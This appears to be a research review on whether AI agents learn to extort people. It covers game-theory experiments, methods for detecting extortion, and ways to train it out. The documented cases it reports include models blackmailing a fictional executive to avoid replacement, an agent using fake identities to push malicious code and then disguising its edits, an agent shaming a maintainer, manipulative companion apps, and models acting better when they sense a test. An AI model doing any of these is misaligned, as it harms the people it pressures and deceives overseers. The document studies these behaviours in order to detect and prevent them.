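| Dezfouli and colleagues | A network that imitated people | Win their trust, then exploit it | A steady unequal split that makes cooperation the best reply |
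| Chasnov and colleagues | Live participants | Move them to its own preferred outcome | A dilemma, and a partner whose moves people can see |
| Musaffar and colleagues | A model of how people's trust changes | Lower their team's score | Any gain for the agent from cooperation |
| Hong and colleagues | Recordings of people working together | Improve their performance | A conflict of interest |

The missing experiment, in which an agent learns a strategy and then plays it against people, looks feasible. Researchers already have records of people playing the prisoner's dilemma, including against fixed extortioners. They could train a network to imitate those people, reward an agent for its total earnings against the network, and then have the agent play new participants. If the agent consistently earned more than the participants, and the participants would have earned less by cooperating less,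 it would have learned to extort people. The researchers could then vary whether participants knew that their partner was an AI and whether it could adapt.

However, such an agent might misjudge people. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a network trained on ordinary play may predict badly once an agent pushes people into situations that were rare in its training data. In the trust game, their agents did slightly worse against people than in simulation. The error could be larger with extortion, because people who normally forgive an occasional defection may stop cooperating altogether once they realise the defections follow a pattern, and records of ordinary play would contain few examples of this.

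## Pressure on people outside laboratory games

Researchers have recorded AI systems threatening, deceiving and pestering people in settings very unlike the prisoner's dilemma. For this to be extortion even in a loose sense, the system must seek a concession, treat the person worse for refusing, and keep doing so until the person learns to give in. A system that can do the first two has *coercive leverage*, the power to make another party concede by treating them worse if they refuse. When interactions repeat, the system can use this leverage to influence how gains are divided over time. None of the best-documented cases clearly meets all three conditions.

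### A threat in an invented workplace

The clearest threats occurred in tests that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran in 2025. In the main scenario of Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a model handled email for an invented company and could send messages without approval. It could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it at 5 p.m. that day. The model's instructions, which did not suggest blackmail, told it to serve American interests, but the executive and the replacement system favoured a more global approach.

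Most of the 16 models threatened in at least some runs to reveal the affair unless the executive stopped their replacement. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model, then repeated it with a replacement model that had the same goals as the original. The table gives the blackmail rates for half the models.

| Model | Replacement with conflicting goals | Replacement with the same goals |
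|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed someone 37% of the time, down from 96%, when it was told not to use personal affairs as leverage.

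The researchers designed the scenario to make blackmail look like the only option that would work. The emails implied that colleagues had failed to change the executive's mind and that the board couldn't be reached. The researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two of the Claude models more likely to misbehave. The percentages therefore don't indicate how often models would blackmail people in ordinary work. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

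These threats tied harm to refusing a concession, but the interaction was not repeated. The executive was fictional, so the tests could not show whether a real one would have given in. A blackmailer depends on the victim believing a threat in advance, whereas an extortioner in a repeated game can let the victim learn from experience.

In some runs, the model revealed the affair without making any demand. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once wrote to the executive's wife, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company. This was sabotage rather than extortion, and it removed the model's leverage, because the executive could no longer keep the affair secret by complying.

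The packaging supplier from earlier could block a purchasing agent's goal by refusing a discount but, unlike this executive, would not be about to shut the agent down. The agent would also be pressuring an outsider on its company's behalf, whereas the models in these tests acted against their own company. Anthropic did not test whether an obstacle as ordinary as a refused discount would lead to threats.

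### A maintainer who refused to approve code

In July 2026, an AI agent put pressure on a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute had asked several models to find protected data in a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 instead tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, was not involved in the test.

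The agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and created fake identities to press one of them to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the agent called the problem an honest mistake and tried to put the malicious code back while appearing to fix it. The agent continued until it had used up the run's text allowance. The maintainer never approved the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

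Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so the test conditions differed from those of public use. Anthropic still called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*, 2026).

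The agent sought a concession and approached the maintainer repeatedly, but none of these accounts describes a threat or a penalty for refusing. It relied on deception, including the false impression that several people supported the change. The repeated messages were a nuisance that would presumably have stopped if the maintainer had agreed, but counting them as a penalty would make ordinary persistent selling a form of extortion too.

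During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by recreating the moment before the agent submitted the code. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the agent continue in a simulation.

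With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. A model's answer to a direct question about pressuring someone may therefore poorly predict what it will do during a long task.

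Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. Its invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers think a drive to complete the task likely caused this, but they had little information about the model's training.

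Eight models were also tested in 100 simulated scenarios that offered similar opportunities. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% or lower for the other six models, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated.

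Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. In Anthropic's earlier blackmail tests, Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it decided that it was being tested. When asked to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs in which it decided it was being tested, compared with 55.1% of those in which it decided the situation was real.

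### An attack after a refusal

Another software maintainer, Shambaugh, did suffer for refusing an agent. He describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) also covered it in February. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code, and he rejected it because the project requires a human who understands each contribution.

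The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his status. It published a second post about the dispute and later apologised. Shambaugh thought probably nobody had told the agent to attack him, but he wrote this before the agent's operator came forward.

Shambaugh saw the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If he was right, the agent sought a concession and treated him worse for refusing. But the passages he quotes contain no offer to withdraw the post if he changed his mind, so the agent may have been retaliating. The apology also makes the incident a poor example of extortion, because a maintainer who is attacked once and then gets an apology has little reason to give in next time.

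Maintainers as a group could still learn to give in, much like the company facing smear campaigns in Christiano's essay. If agents often attacked people who rejected their code, maintainers who read about the attacks might start accepting more code from agents, even if no agent dealt with the same person twice. A single incident isn't enough to tell whether this is happening.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

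Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most earn more when people use them for longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, therefore looked for pressure at the moment when a user says goodbye, using six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

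On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. When a reply was manipulative, the app most often suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In 21% of these replies, it implied that leaving would hurt it, and in 13% it used the language of physical restraint, as if the user needed its permission to go.

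In an experiment to measure the effect on people, 1,161 adults in the United States chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Companion's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
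| A pretence of grabbing the person's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A complaint that it hadn't had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the person was leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A plea not to abandon it | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, but the most effective one offered something instead of threatening a loss. Many people who stayed were not giving in. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person had replied at least once, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Some stayed to be polite and others to object.

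The companions sought a concession, and some of their replies made leaving unpleasant. But people could still end the conversation with a button, even when a companion pretended to restrain them, and each person encountered the tactic in only one conversation. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, and coercive or needy language had the worst effects. Becks and Milinski's students were similarly reluctant to play again with partners who had extorted them, but they could not leave as app users can.

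Leaving may be harder for someone who has grown attached to a companion. De Freitas and colleagues note that some users of the companion app Replika reacted with something like grief when the company removed its erotic role-play feature. An app could withhold something that attached users value. If a companion became colder after every short session and warmer after every long one, users might learn to stay longer without receiving a threat. This would be implicit extortion, but the study did not test for it.

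The study also cannot show how the apps came to respond this way. Their developers may have written the tactics into the companions' instructions, the underlying models may have learned them from fiction about needy lovers, or training may have reinforced whatever kept users talking.

### How people's reactions could teach leverage

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the last of these routes directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each training cycle, the model talked with simulated users who rated its replies good or bad. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst. They did not tell it to manipulate anyone.

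In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of booking. In a therapy setting, where users wanted approval for harmful habits such as drug use, it learned to encourage those habits.

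The model could also learn to manipulate only some people. In another version of the therapy setting, just 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. The model learned to identify the 2% from their background information and give them harmful encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. A company that checked a random sample of these conversations could easily miss the problem.

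Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data did not reliably prevent manipulation. When the researchers used another model as the filter, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but more often steered users away from booking. Steering also earned good ratings, and the filter was less likely to catch it.

Williams and colleagues also found that the trained model's written reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They called this motivated reasoning, a term AISI's researchers used for Mythos 5 nearly two years later. In both cases, the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

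The model got good ratings by pleasing or deceiving the simulated users and did not punish them for bad ratings, so it did not extort them. But the same process could teach an agent to use leverage. Suppose a firm rewards its purchasing agent whenever a supplier agrees to a discount. The agent's messages vary by chance, and a few mention that the firm is reviewing its suppliers. If suppliers agree more often after reading this, training will make such messages more common. The agent can learn this without a payoff table, an extortion formula or an instruction to threaten anyone. If only small suppliers that depend on the firm give in, the agent may learn to send such messages only to them.

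Rewarding an agent for each separate discount would teach it only part of extortion. It would gain nothing from carrying out a threat that costs the firm money, because any benefit would come in later negotiations. It would also have no reason to treat suppliers well after they agree, so it might press them again immediately. To learn both behaviors, it would normally need a reward that covers a series of negotiations, like the one that led to extortion in the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues.

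Williams and colleagues trained on only one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not make harmful behaviour significantly worse. They attribute this to the limits of their method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-term training improves. Their users were also simulated, so the targeting result depends on a few real people rewarding harmful replies as the simulated users did.

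### Threats without a shared gain

A person who gives in to an extortionate strategy still keeps part of a shared gain. By contrast, an executive who gave in to blackmail would only have avoided the threatened harm, and a maintainer who approved malicious code would have ended up worse off than by refusing.

None of these studies measured both sides' gains, so none has the data needed to calculate an extortion factor. The agents that pressed the executive and the maintainer were also seeking a single concession, so they had no reason to leave the other side anything in return. To sustain an unequal split, an extortioner must reward compliance often enough to keep the victim cooperating. These cases are good evidence that AI systems will sometimes press people without being told to, but not that they would reward compliance in this way.

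## Detecting extortion in an agent's behaviour

To tell whether an agent is extorting someone, a tester has to know how the agent responds to cooperation and to refusal, and what each response is worth to the other side. This is easiest in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the tester knows the payoffs and can count the responses.

### Measuring the fit

A tester can ask a language model what it would do after each outcome, as Pal and colleagues did. With other agents, the tester has to let the agent play and count how often it cooperates after each outcome. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper, Glynatsi and Gillard give the example of an extortioner with χ = 2 playing 20 rounds against a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting.

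| Previous outcome | Times it occurred | Times the extortioner then cooperated | Estimated probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| CD | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| DC | 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DD | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These estimates come from an extortioner's play, but they do not satisfy the extortion formula exactly. Knight and colleagues therefore find the values of χ and φ that bring the formula closest to the estimates, then add up the squares of the four remaining differences to get a fitting error. In this example the closest match has χ = 1.94 and φ = 0.08, which gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.30, 0.475 and 0, with a fitting error of 0.04. The fitted χ is this close to the true value after 20 rounds partly by luck.

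The tester needs both numbers. This is what the method gives for some familiar strategies when their probabilities are known exactly:

| Strategy | Fitted χ | Fitting error |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, χ = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect | −2.89 | 0.06 |
| Grim trigger | 16 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 16 | 1.24 |
| Always cooperate | 0.06 | 1.24 |

Win-stay lose-shift has a high χ, but the formula fits it too poorly for that value to indicate extortion. Always defect fits fairly well, but its χ is negative, so it isn't extortionate either. Grim trigger is harder to classify because Knight and colleagues do not say how small the fitting error has to be.

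A small error can also be misleading. In the long games that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran, GPT-4o mini cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, 16% after being exploited, 33% after exploiting its opponent and 9% after mutual defection. These rates give χ = 2.3 with an error of only 0.07, although the model cooperated on 88% of its moves. Against someone who always cooperates, a true extortioner with χ = 2.3 would defect in about 29% of rounds, but GPT-4o mini would defect in about 2% at these rates.

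The method goes wrong here because it gives all four probabilities equal weight. The nearest extortioner cooperates 82% of the time after mutual cooperation. The gap between 82% and 99% adds little to the error, but it largely determines how well a cooperative partner does. A tester should therefore check that probability separately and compare the two players' actual scores.

### Strategies that treat opponents differently

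Knight and colleagues checked their method on strategies whose extortion factor χ they already knew. With 2,000 rounds per match and 60 repetitions, it recovered values of 2, 3 and 10 to within 0.01. They then applied it to a tournament of 204 strategies. The extortioners with factors of 2, 3 and 4 each won at least 85% of their matches but finished between 200th and 202nd on points.

The highest scorers included strategies from Harper and colleagues' search, which had rewarded total points. These strategies showed little sign of extortion in their overall results. But when Knight and colleagues measured the fit separately for each opponent, the strategies fitted the formula poorly against other high scorers and better against weak ones. The researchers concluded that the strategies extort weak opponents and cooperate with strong ones.

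This is good evidence that the strategies treat opponents differently, but weaker evidence that they extort any of them. Constant defection also has a low error, and mutual defection was common in matches against the weakest opponents.

Some of the high errors come from the way missing data were filled in. If two players always cooperate, three of the four outcomes never occur, so the data don't show how either player would respond to them. Knight and colleagues filled in the missing probabilities of cooperating with the player's overall cooperation rate. This makes tit-for-tat look like always cooperate whenever it meets an opponent that keeps cooperating. Tit-for-tat's average error in the tournament was 0.77, although its rule fits the formula perfectly with χ = 1. Payne and Alloui-Cros avoided this problem by leaving the missing entries blank, but that leaves the strategy only partly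 known.

### How many rounds a test needs

An extortioner with χ = 3 cooperates with probability 0.692 in a round that follows mutual cooperation, so its chance of getting through ten such rounds without defecting is only 2.5% (0.692¹⁰ ≈ 0.025). For a milder extortioner with χ = 1.5, the chance is 21%. The last column of the table gives the number of such rounds needed for this chance to fall below 5%.

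| Extortioner | Cooperates after mutual cooperation | Chance of no defection in 10 such rounds | Such rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ = 3 | 0.692 | 2.5% | 9 |
| χ = 3, half the φ | 0.846 | 19% | 18 |
| χ = 1.5 | 0.857 | 21% | 20 |
| χ = 1.5, half the φ | 0.929 | 48% | 41 |
| χ = 1.1 | 0.963 | 69% | 80 |

The test takes more than nine rounds of play, because only rounds that follow mutual cooperation count. An extortioner with χ = 3 reaches mutual cooperation in 64% of rounds with a partner who always cooperates, so getting nine rounds that count takes about 14 rounds. If the partner decides by coin toss each round, the share falls to 15% and the test takes about 62 rounds.

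A smaller φ makes the test much longer. At a tenth of the largest φ, even an extortioner with χ = 3 would have to play 96 such rounds before the chance that it had never defected in them fell below 5%.

Methods that match play to a list of known strategies also have trouble with short games. Huynh and colleagues trained their classifier on 10,000 artificial ten-round games. It identified the strategy with high confidence in 81% of the language models' games, but about a quarter of those fitted more than one strategy. Fontana and colleagues scored each strategy on a list by how likely it was to have produced the observed moves. Researchers could add extortionate strategies to either list, but ten rounds would rarely be enough to identify a mildly extortionate one.

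### Fair players who make mistakes

A defection does not prove extortion. For example, a tit-for-tat player who makes the wrong move 5% of the time cooperates with probabilities 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05 after CC, CD, DC and DD (its own move listed first). These probabilities fit an extortioner with χ = 1.06 almost perfectly, with an error of 0.004.

Mistakes look more like extortion when they all favour the player. Knight and colleagues' tournament included a strategy called Joss, which plays tit-for-tat but defects one time in ten when tit-for-tat would cooperate. The method gives Joss χ = 1.24 and an error of 0.0006. A purchasing agent meant to pay fairly would get the same result if faulty delivery records led it to wrongly dispute a tenth of its invoices.

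Strong extortion takes fewer rounds to detect than weak extortion. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an extortioner and a 5% risk of falsely flagging a fair player that defects by mistake 10% of the time. The tester needs about 20 rounds that follow mutual cooperation if the extortioner has χ = 3, and about 340 if χ = 1.5. A developer can simulate 340 rounds in an afternoon, but a supplier with one order a week would need more than six years.

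The supplier could instead check whom the mistakes favour. Faulty records should sometimes make the agent pay an invoice it had good reason to dispute. If nearly all the mistakes save the firm money, faulty records are an unlikely explanation, although a one-sided software fault could produce the same pattern.

### A panel of test partners

The choice of test partner can hide or reveal extortion. The table gives long-run average scores for three agents and their partners, with the agent's score first. The last partner uses the generous strategy with a factor of three, which is unbending.

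| Test partner | Agent plays tit-for-tat | Agent extorts, χ = 3 | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 5, 0 |
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Generous | 3, 3 | 2.50, 1.50 | 2.23, 0.69 |

Playing the agent against tit-for-tat cannot distinguish an extortioner from a constant defector, and the agent's score against always defect cannot distinguish any of the three. Always defect is still useful for checking whether the agent is ever the first to resume cooperation, which an extortioner never is. The unbending partner can show whether an agent that can change its strategy demands less when extortion no longer benefits it.

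A tester can also check for extortion without estimating the four probabilities, by having partners cooperate at random in 0%, 50% and 100% of rounds and comparing the two sides' gains above the mutual-defection payoff. If the agent is the χ = 3 extortioner, it gains 0, 1.56 and 2.73, while its partners gain 0, 0.52 and 0.91. The threefold ratio would also appear if the agent used a much longer memory.

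Researchers should test an agent against a wide range of opponents rather than a handful of familiar ones. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies, including some tournaments with random errors or uncertain endings. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament, and the winners of earlier, smaller tournaments were no longer among the best. Similarly, an agent that treats four test partners fairly might treat a fifth very differently.

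### Partners that learn

Every partner so far follows a fixed rule, so an agent that extorts only partners who learn could pass all those tests. Suppose the agent can work out whom it is playing and maximises its total reward. It should always defect against a partner who always cooperates, since that earns the most, and cooperate with tit-for-tat. It has no reason to extort either of them, because neither will change in response. A tester would see it exploit partners who always cooperate and deal fairly with those who reciprocate.

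If a wary supplier learns from experience, an agent can earn more by teaching the supplier to cooperate, as Meulemans and colleagues' agents did with naive learners.

Affonso used fixed opponents so that every model would face the same test, without differences in how opponents adapt affecting the comparison. But this also removes the adaptation that lets an agent benefit from extortion.

The panel therefore needs at least one learner, preferably several that start with different levels of trust and adapt at different speeds. Meulemans and colleagues ran a version of this test by freezing a trained agent and having a new naive learner play against it. The tester should follow both sides' scores over time, because an agent that cooperates early and exploits later can look fair on average.

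A control could show whether the agent is responding to its partner's learning. The tester would record a learner's moves in one game and replay them to a fresh copy of the agent, regardless of what that copy does. Both copies face a partner who becomes more cooperative, but only the original partner is learning from how the agent treats it. If the fresh copy drops its demands or simply defects once it notices that the recorded partner doesn't respond, the original copy's behaviour probably depended on its partner's ability to learn.

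The last member of the panel is a simulated person. A very simple version could cooperate 81% of the time after the agent cooperates and 22% after it defects, like the students in the German experiment. It would reproduce their reluctance to give in, but not their learning. Researchers could also use a language model. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tests how well five families of open models reproduce human play over 100 rounds, against either the same opponent throughout or changing opponents. Any simulation should match records of people who played against extortioners.

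### Replaying a refusal

A purchasing agent works mostly through messages, and "cooperate" and "defect" do not capture everything it can do. A tester could still apply the same idea by giving the agent the same case several times, changing only whether the other person concedes or refuses, and measuring whether the agent's later help depends on that response. None of the studies reviewed here did this, so the following design is a proposal.

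Suppose that in two versions of a test, the agent asks the packaging supplier for a 5% discount. The supplier agrees in one and politely refuses in the other. In a third version, the agent doesn't ask for anything. In each version, the supplier then asks the agent to correct an invoice error, a correction the firm owes regardless of the discount. The tester scores how quickly and fully the agent does so. The third version is a baseline that lets the tester tell a penalty for refusing from a bonus for agreeing.

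The later request should be for something the supplier is entitled to in any case. A firm can reasonably order less from a supplier that charges more, but it has no good reason to delay paying an undisputed bill. The tester should also vary the wording of the refusal, since an agent might react to a brusque tone rather than to the refusal itself.

A single refusal would show only whether the agent retaliates, so a test for extortion should have the supplier refuse several times and then concede. If the agent's help gets worse with each refusal and recovers after the concession, the supplier would learn to give in, as in Christiano's essay, even if no message contained a threat. The tester should also estimate what both sides gain, because if conceding leaves the supplier worse off than walking away, the agent is applying a different kind of pressure.

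Such a test can be fairly small if the effect is large. If the agent corrects the invoice 90% of the time after a concession and 70% after a refusal, about 60 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate after a refusal is 85%, the tester needs nearly 700 runs of each version for the same chance.

Parts of this design already exist. AISI's researchers replayed the moment before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code, changing what the agent knew about the maintainer. Anwar and Georgalos classified every chat message in their experiment by the game strategy it expressed, checked their classifications against those of human coders, and linked each message to the sender's next move. A tester could classify an agent's demands, promises and threats in the same way and check whether it acts on them.

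### What manipulation tests measure

AI developers and government institutes have run much larger tests of how models influence people, but these mostly don't cover extortion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro try to influence people's views and choices on public policy, investments and food supplements. The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, about a third of whom read information cards instead of talking to the model.

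The researchers define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, and distinguish it from coercion, which restricts a person's options. Extortion is closer to coercion because the victim may be reasoning well. For example, a supplier may have good reason to grant a discount if its invoices go unpaid every time it refuses one.

In the policy conversations, a judge model checked replies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they specified only a hidden goal. A purchasing agent that politely delayed payments after each refusal would show none of these cues.

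Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues at more than three times the rate when they told the model to manipulate people, but the instructions often made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Tests for extortion should therefore measure separately how often an agent applies pressure and how often people give in. The researchers also found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated users than with real ones, so testing an agent on a simulated supplier might give a misleading rate of pressure.

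Other large studies measure persuasion or deception. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes experiments in which more than 76,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on trials with almost 100,000 people, the speaker reports that AI systems were better than humans at getting secrets out of people. The 16,000 participants in that part had an incentive not to tell an AI anything. This test is closer to extortion than the political discussions are, because giving in was against the participants' interests, but the AI obtained the secrets by deceiving people instead of making them worse off for refusing.

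Tests should also check whether an agent will use extortion when an operator asks it to. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request. A similar test could ask models to extort a supplier, with some requests worded explicitly and others in the language of cost-cutting.

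A good test result in one setting may be a poor predictor of a model's behaviour in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding tested six models in settings that included bargaining, sales and committee work. They ranked the models in each setting by how often they manipulated, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

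In Zaman and colleagues' bargaining task, two agents divided points in proportion to how much each claimed to value them. Under a minimal prompt, models lied about this value in 1% (Llama 3.3) to 47% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of cases. All six models stopped lying when the prompt forbade manipulation. A developer should therefore test a purchasing agent on purchasing, with the same instructions and rewards it will have when deployed. Google DeepMind (2026) planned to study next how a model's ability to act as an agent affects manipulation.

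### Agents that recognise a test

All these tests assume that the agent behaves as it would in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional executive far less often when it decided it was being tested, and a purchasing agent might similarly stop extorting suppliers during a test. If the agent recognised 80% of the tests, and extorted in 5% of those but in 50% of the cases it thought were real, the tester would measure a rate of only 14%.

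Results can also look worse when a model recognises that it is playing a game, because it may then see no harm in exploiting the other player. Mythos 5, for example, had persuaded itself that the real maintainer was simulated. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's 122 runs.

The prisoner's dilemma must be among the easiest tests for a model to recognise. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked their models to explain each move and had two other models classify a tenth of the explanations. In about three quarters of the explanations on which the classifiers agreed, the model considered what kind of opponent it faced, and some explanations mentioned tit-for-tat by name. A model could still recognise the game from its payoffs even if the moves were called "blue" and "yellow".

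Testers can make a test harder for an agent to recognise by building cases from its real correspondence, and can compare the results with those from an obvious game. They can also sort runs by whether the agent's written reasoning mentions a test, although an agent may recognise one without mentioning it.

The most realistic evidence would come from the agent's actual dealings. A firm could ask some willing suppliers to refuse discounts at random and then compare how the agent treated them. Pooling records from 200 suppliers with weekly orders would also give the firm about 10,000 rounds a year, far more than the tests above require, but it can hide selective extortion. If the agent extorted four of the 200 with χ = 3 and always cooperated with the rest, it would defect after well under 1% of all mutual cooperations, a rate that looks like occasional mistakes. The firm would have to examine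 suppliers separately, starting with those that depend most on the firm.

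## Making extortion unprofitable or forbidden

A developer who finds a purchasing agent extorting suppliers will probably try to retrain it. If the agent learned to extort because extortion was profitable, the developer can train it with partners who make extortion unprofitable, or reward it for something other than its own income. The suppliers can't retrain the agent, so they have to rely on contracts, other customers, or rules that someone else enforces.

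### Training partners who refuse

Suppose some of an agent's training partners play tit-for-tat, and the rest end up cooperating whatever it does. Extorting with χ = 3 earns 1 point a round from the first group and 3.73 from the second, while playing fair earns 3 from both. If the agent uses the same strategy with everyone, extortion earns less than playing fair once more than 27% of the partners play tit-for-tat. If the first group instead uses the milder, unbending generous strategy with a factor of three, its share has to exceed 59%.

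But an agent that can tell its partners apart will treat them differently. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained in mixed groups extorted only the partners that could not shape them in return. A family business with one large customer has little power to shape the customer's agent, so this kind of training would protect the business only if the agent mistook it for a partner with more power. Since many people resist unfair treatment, the agent might learn to demand less from stubborn suppliers and more from those who can't risk a dispute.

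A developer could make that sorting harder by including partners who give in for a long time and then leave without warning. The agent could then no longer rely on early compliance to identify a safe victim. None of the studies reviewed here tried this.

### Rewarding the agent for more than its own income

The developer could instead add part of the partner's score to the agent's reward. With the conventional payoffs, when the agent defects against a cooperator, it gains 2 points and the partner loses 3. An agent that values the partner's points more than two thirds as much as its own therefore has no reason to extort a partner who always cooperates, whatever the extortion factor χ.

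A partner who always defects can exploit this agent. By cooperating, the agent loses 1 point and gives the partner 4, so it will keep cooperating if it values the partner's points at more than a quarter of its own. Any weight large enough to prevent extortion also makes the agent give in to a constant defector, unless it expects punishment to change the partner's behaviour. A model trained never to punish has the same weakness, since nobody loses anything by cheating it. Suppliers would soon learn they could ship late, and the firm would replace the agent with a harsher one.

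One way round this is to penalise the agent only for being ahead. If the penalty is more than 0.4 points of reward for each point of its average lead, extorting a constant cooperator is no longer profitable. The agent can still retaliate against a constant defector without penalty, because it can never get ahead of one. But the agent has to estimate what each outcome is worth to the supplier, which would have an incentive to understate its own gains.

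A reward based on duties could avoid that estimate by penalising the agent for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. An agent that follows this rule always cooperates after CC and DC. Extortion with χ above 1 requires the agent to defect sometimes after CC, so the rule excludes every extortionate strategy while permitting tit-for-tat. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as cooperation. If the agent treats a supplier's refusal to give a discount as defection, it could punish the supplier without breaking the rule.

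Tennant and colleagues have trained language models in repeated games using one set of moral rewards based on utilitarian ethics, which judges outcomes, and another based on duties. According to *MoralReason* (2025), the training carried over to similar games, but the number of training steps and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to know how far it generalises. Interactions involving invoices and delivery dates are very different from games with two moves.

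Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples instead of using rewards. For the examples, they calculated the best moves for two kinds of player in a prisoner's dilemma where one side moves first. One kind was purely self-interested, and the other also gave weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did. An operator with access to fine-tuning could use the same procedure to make a model more selfish.

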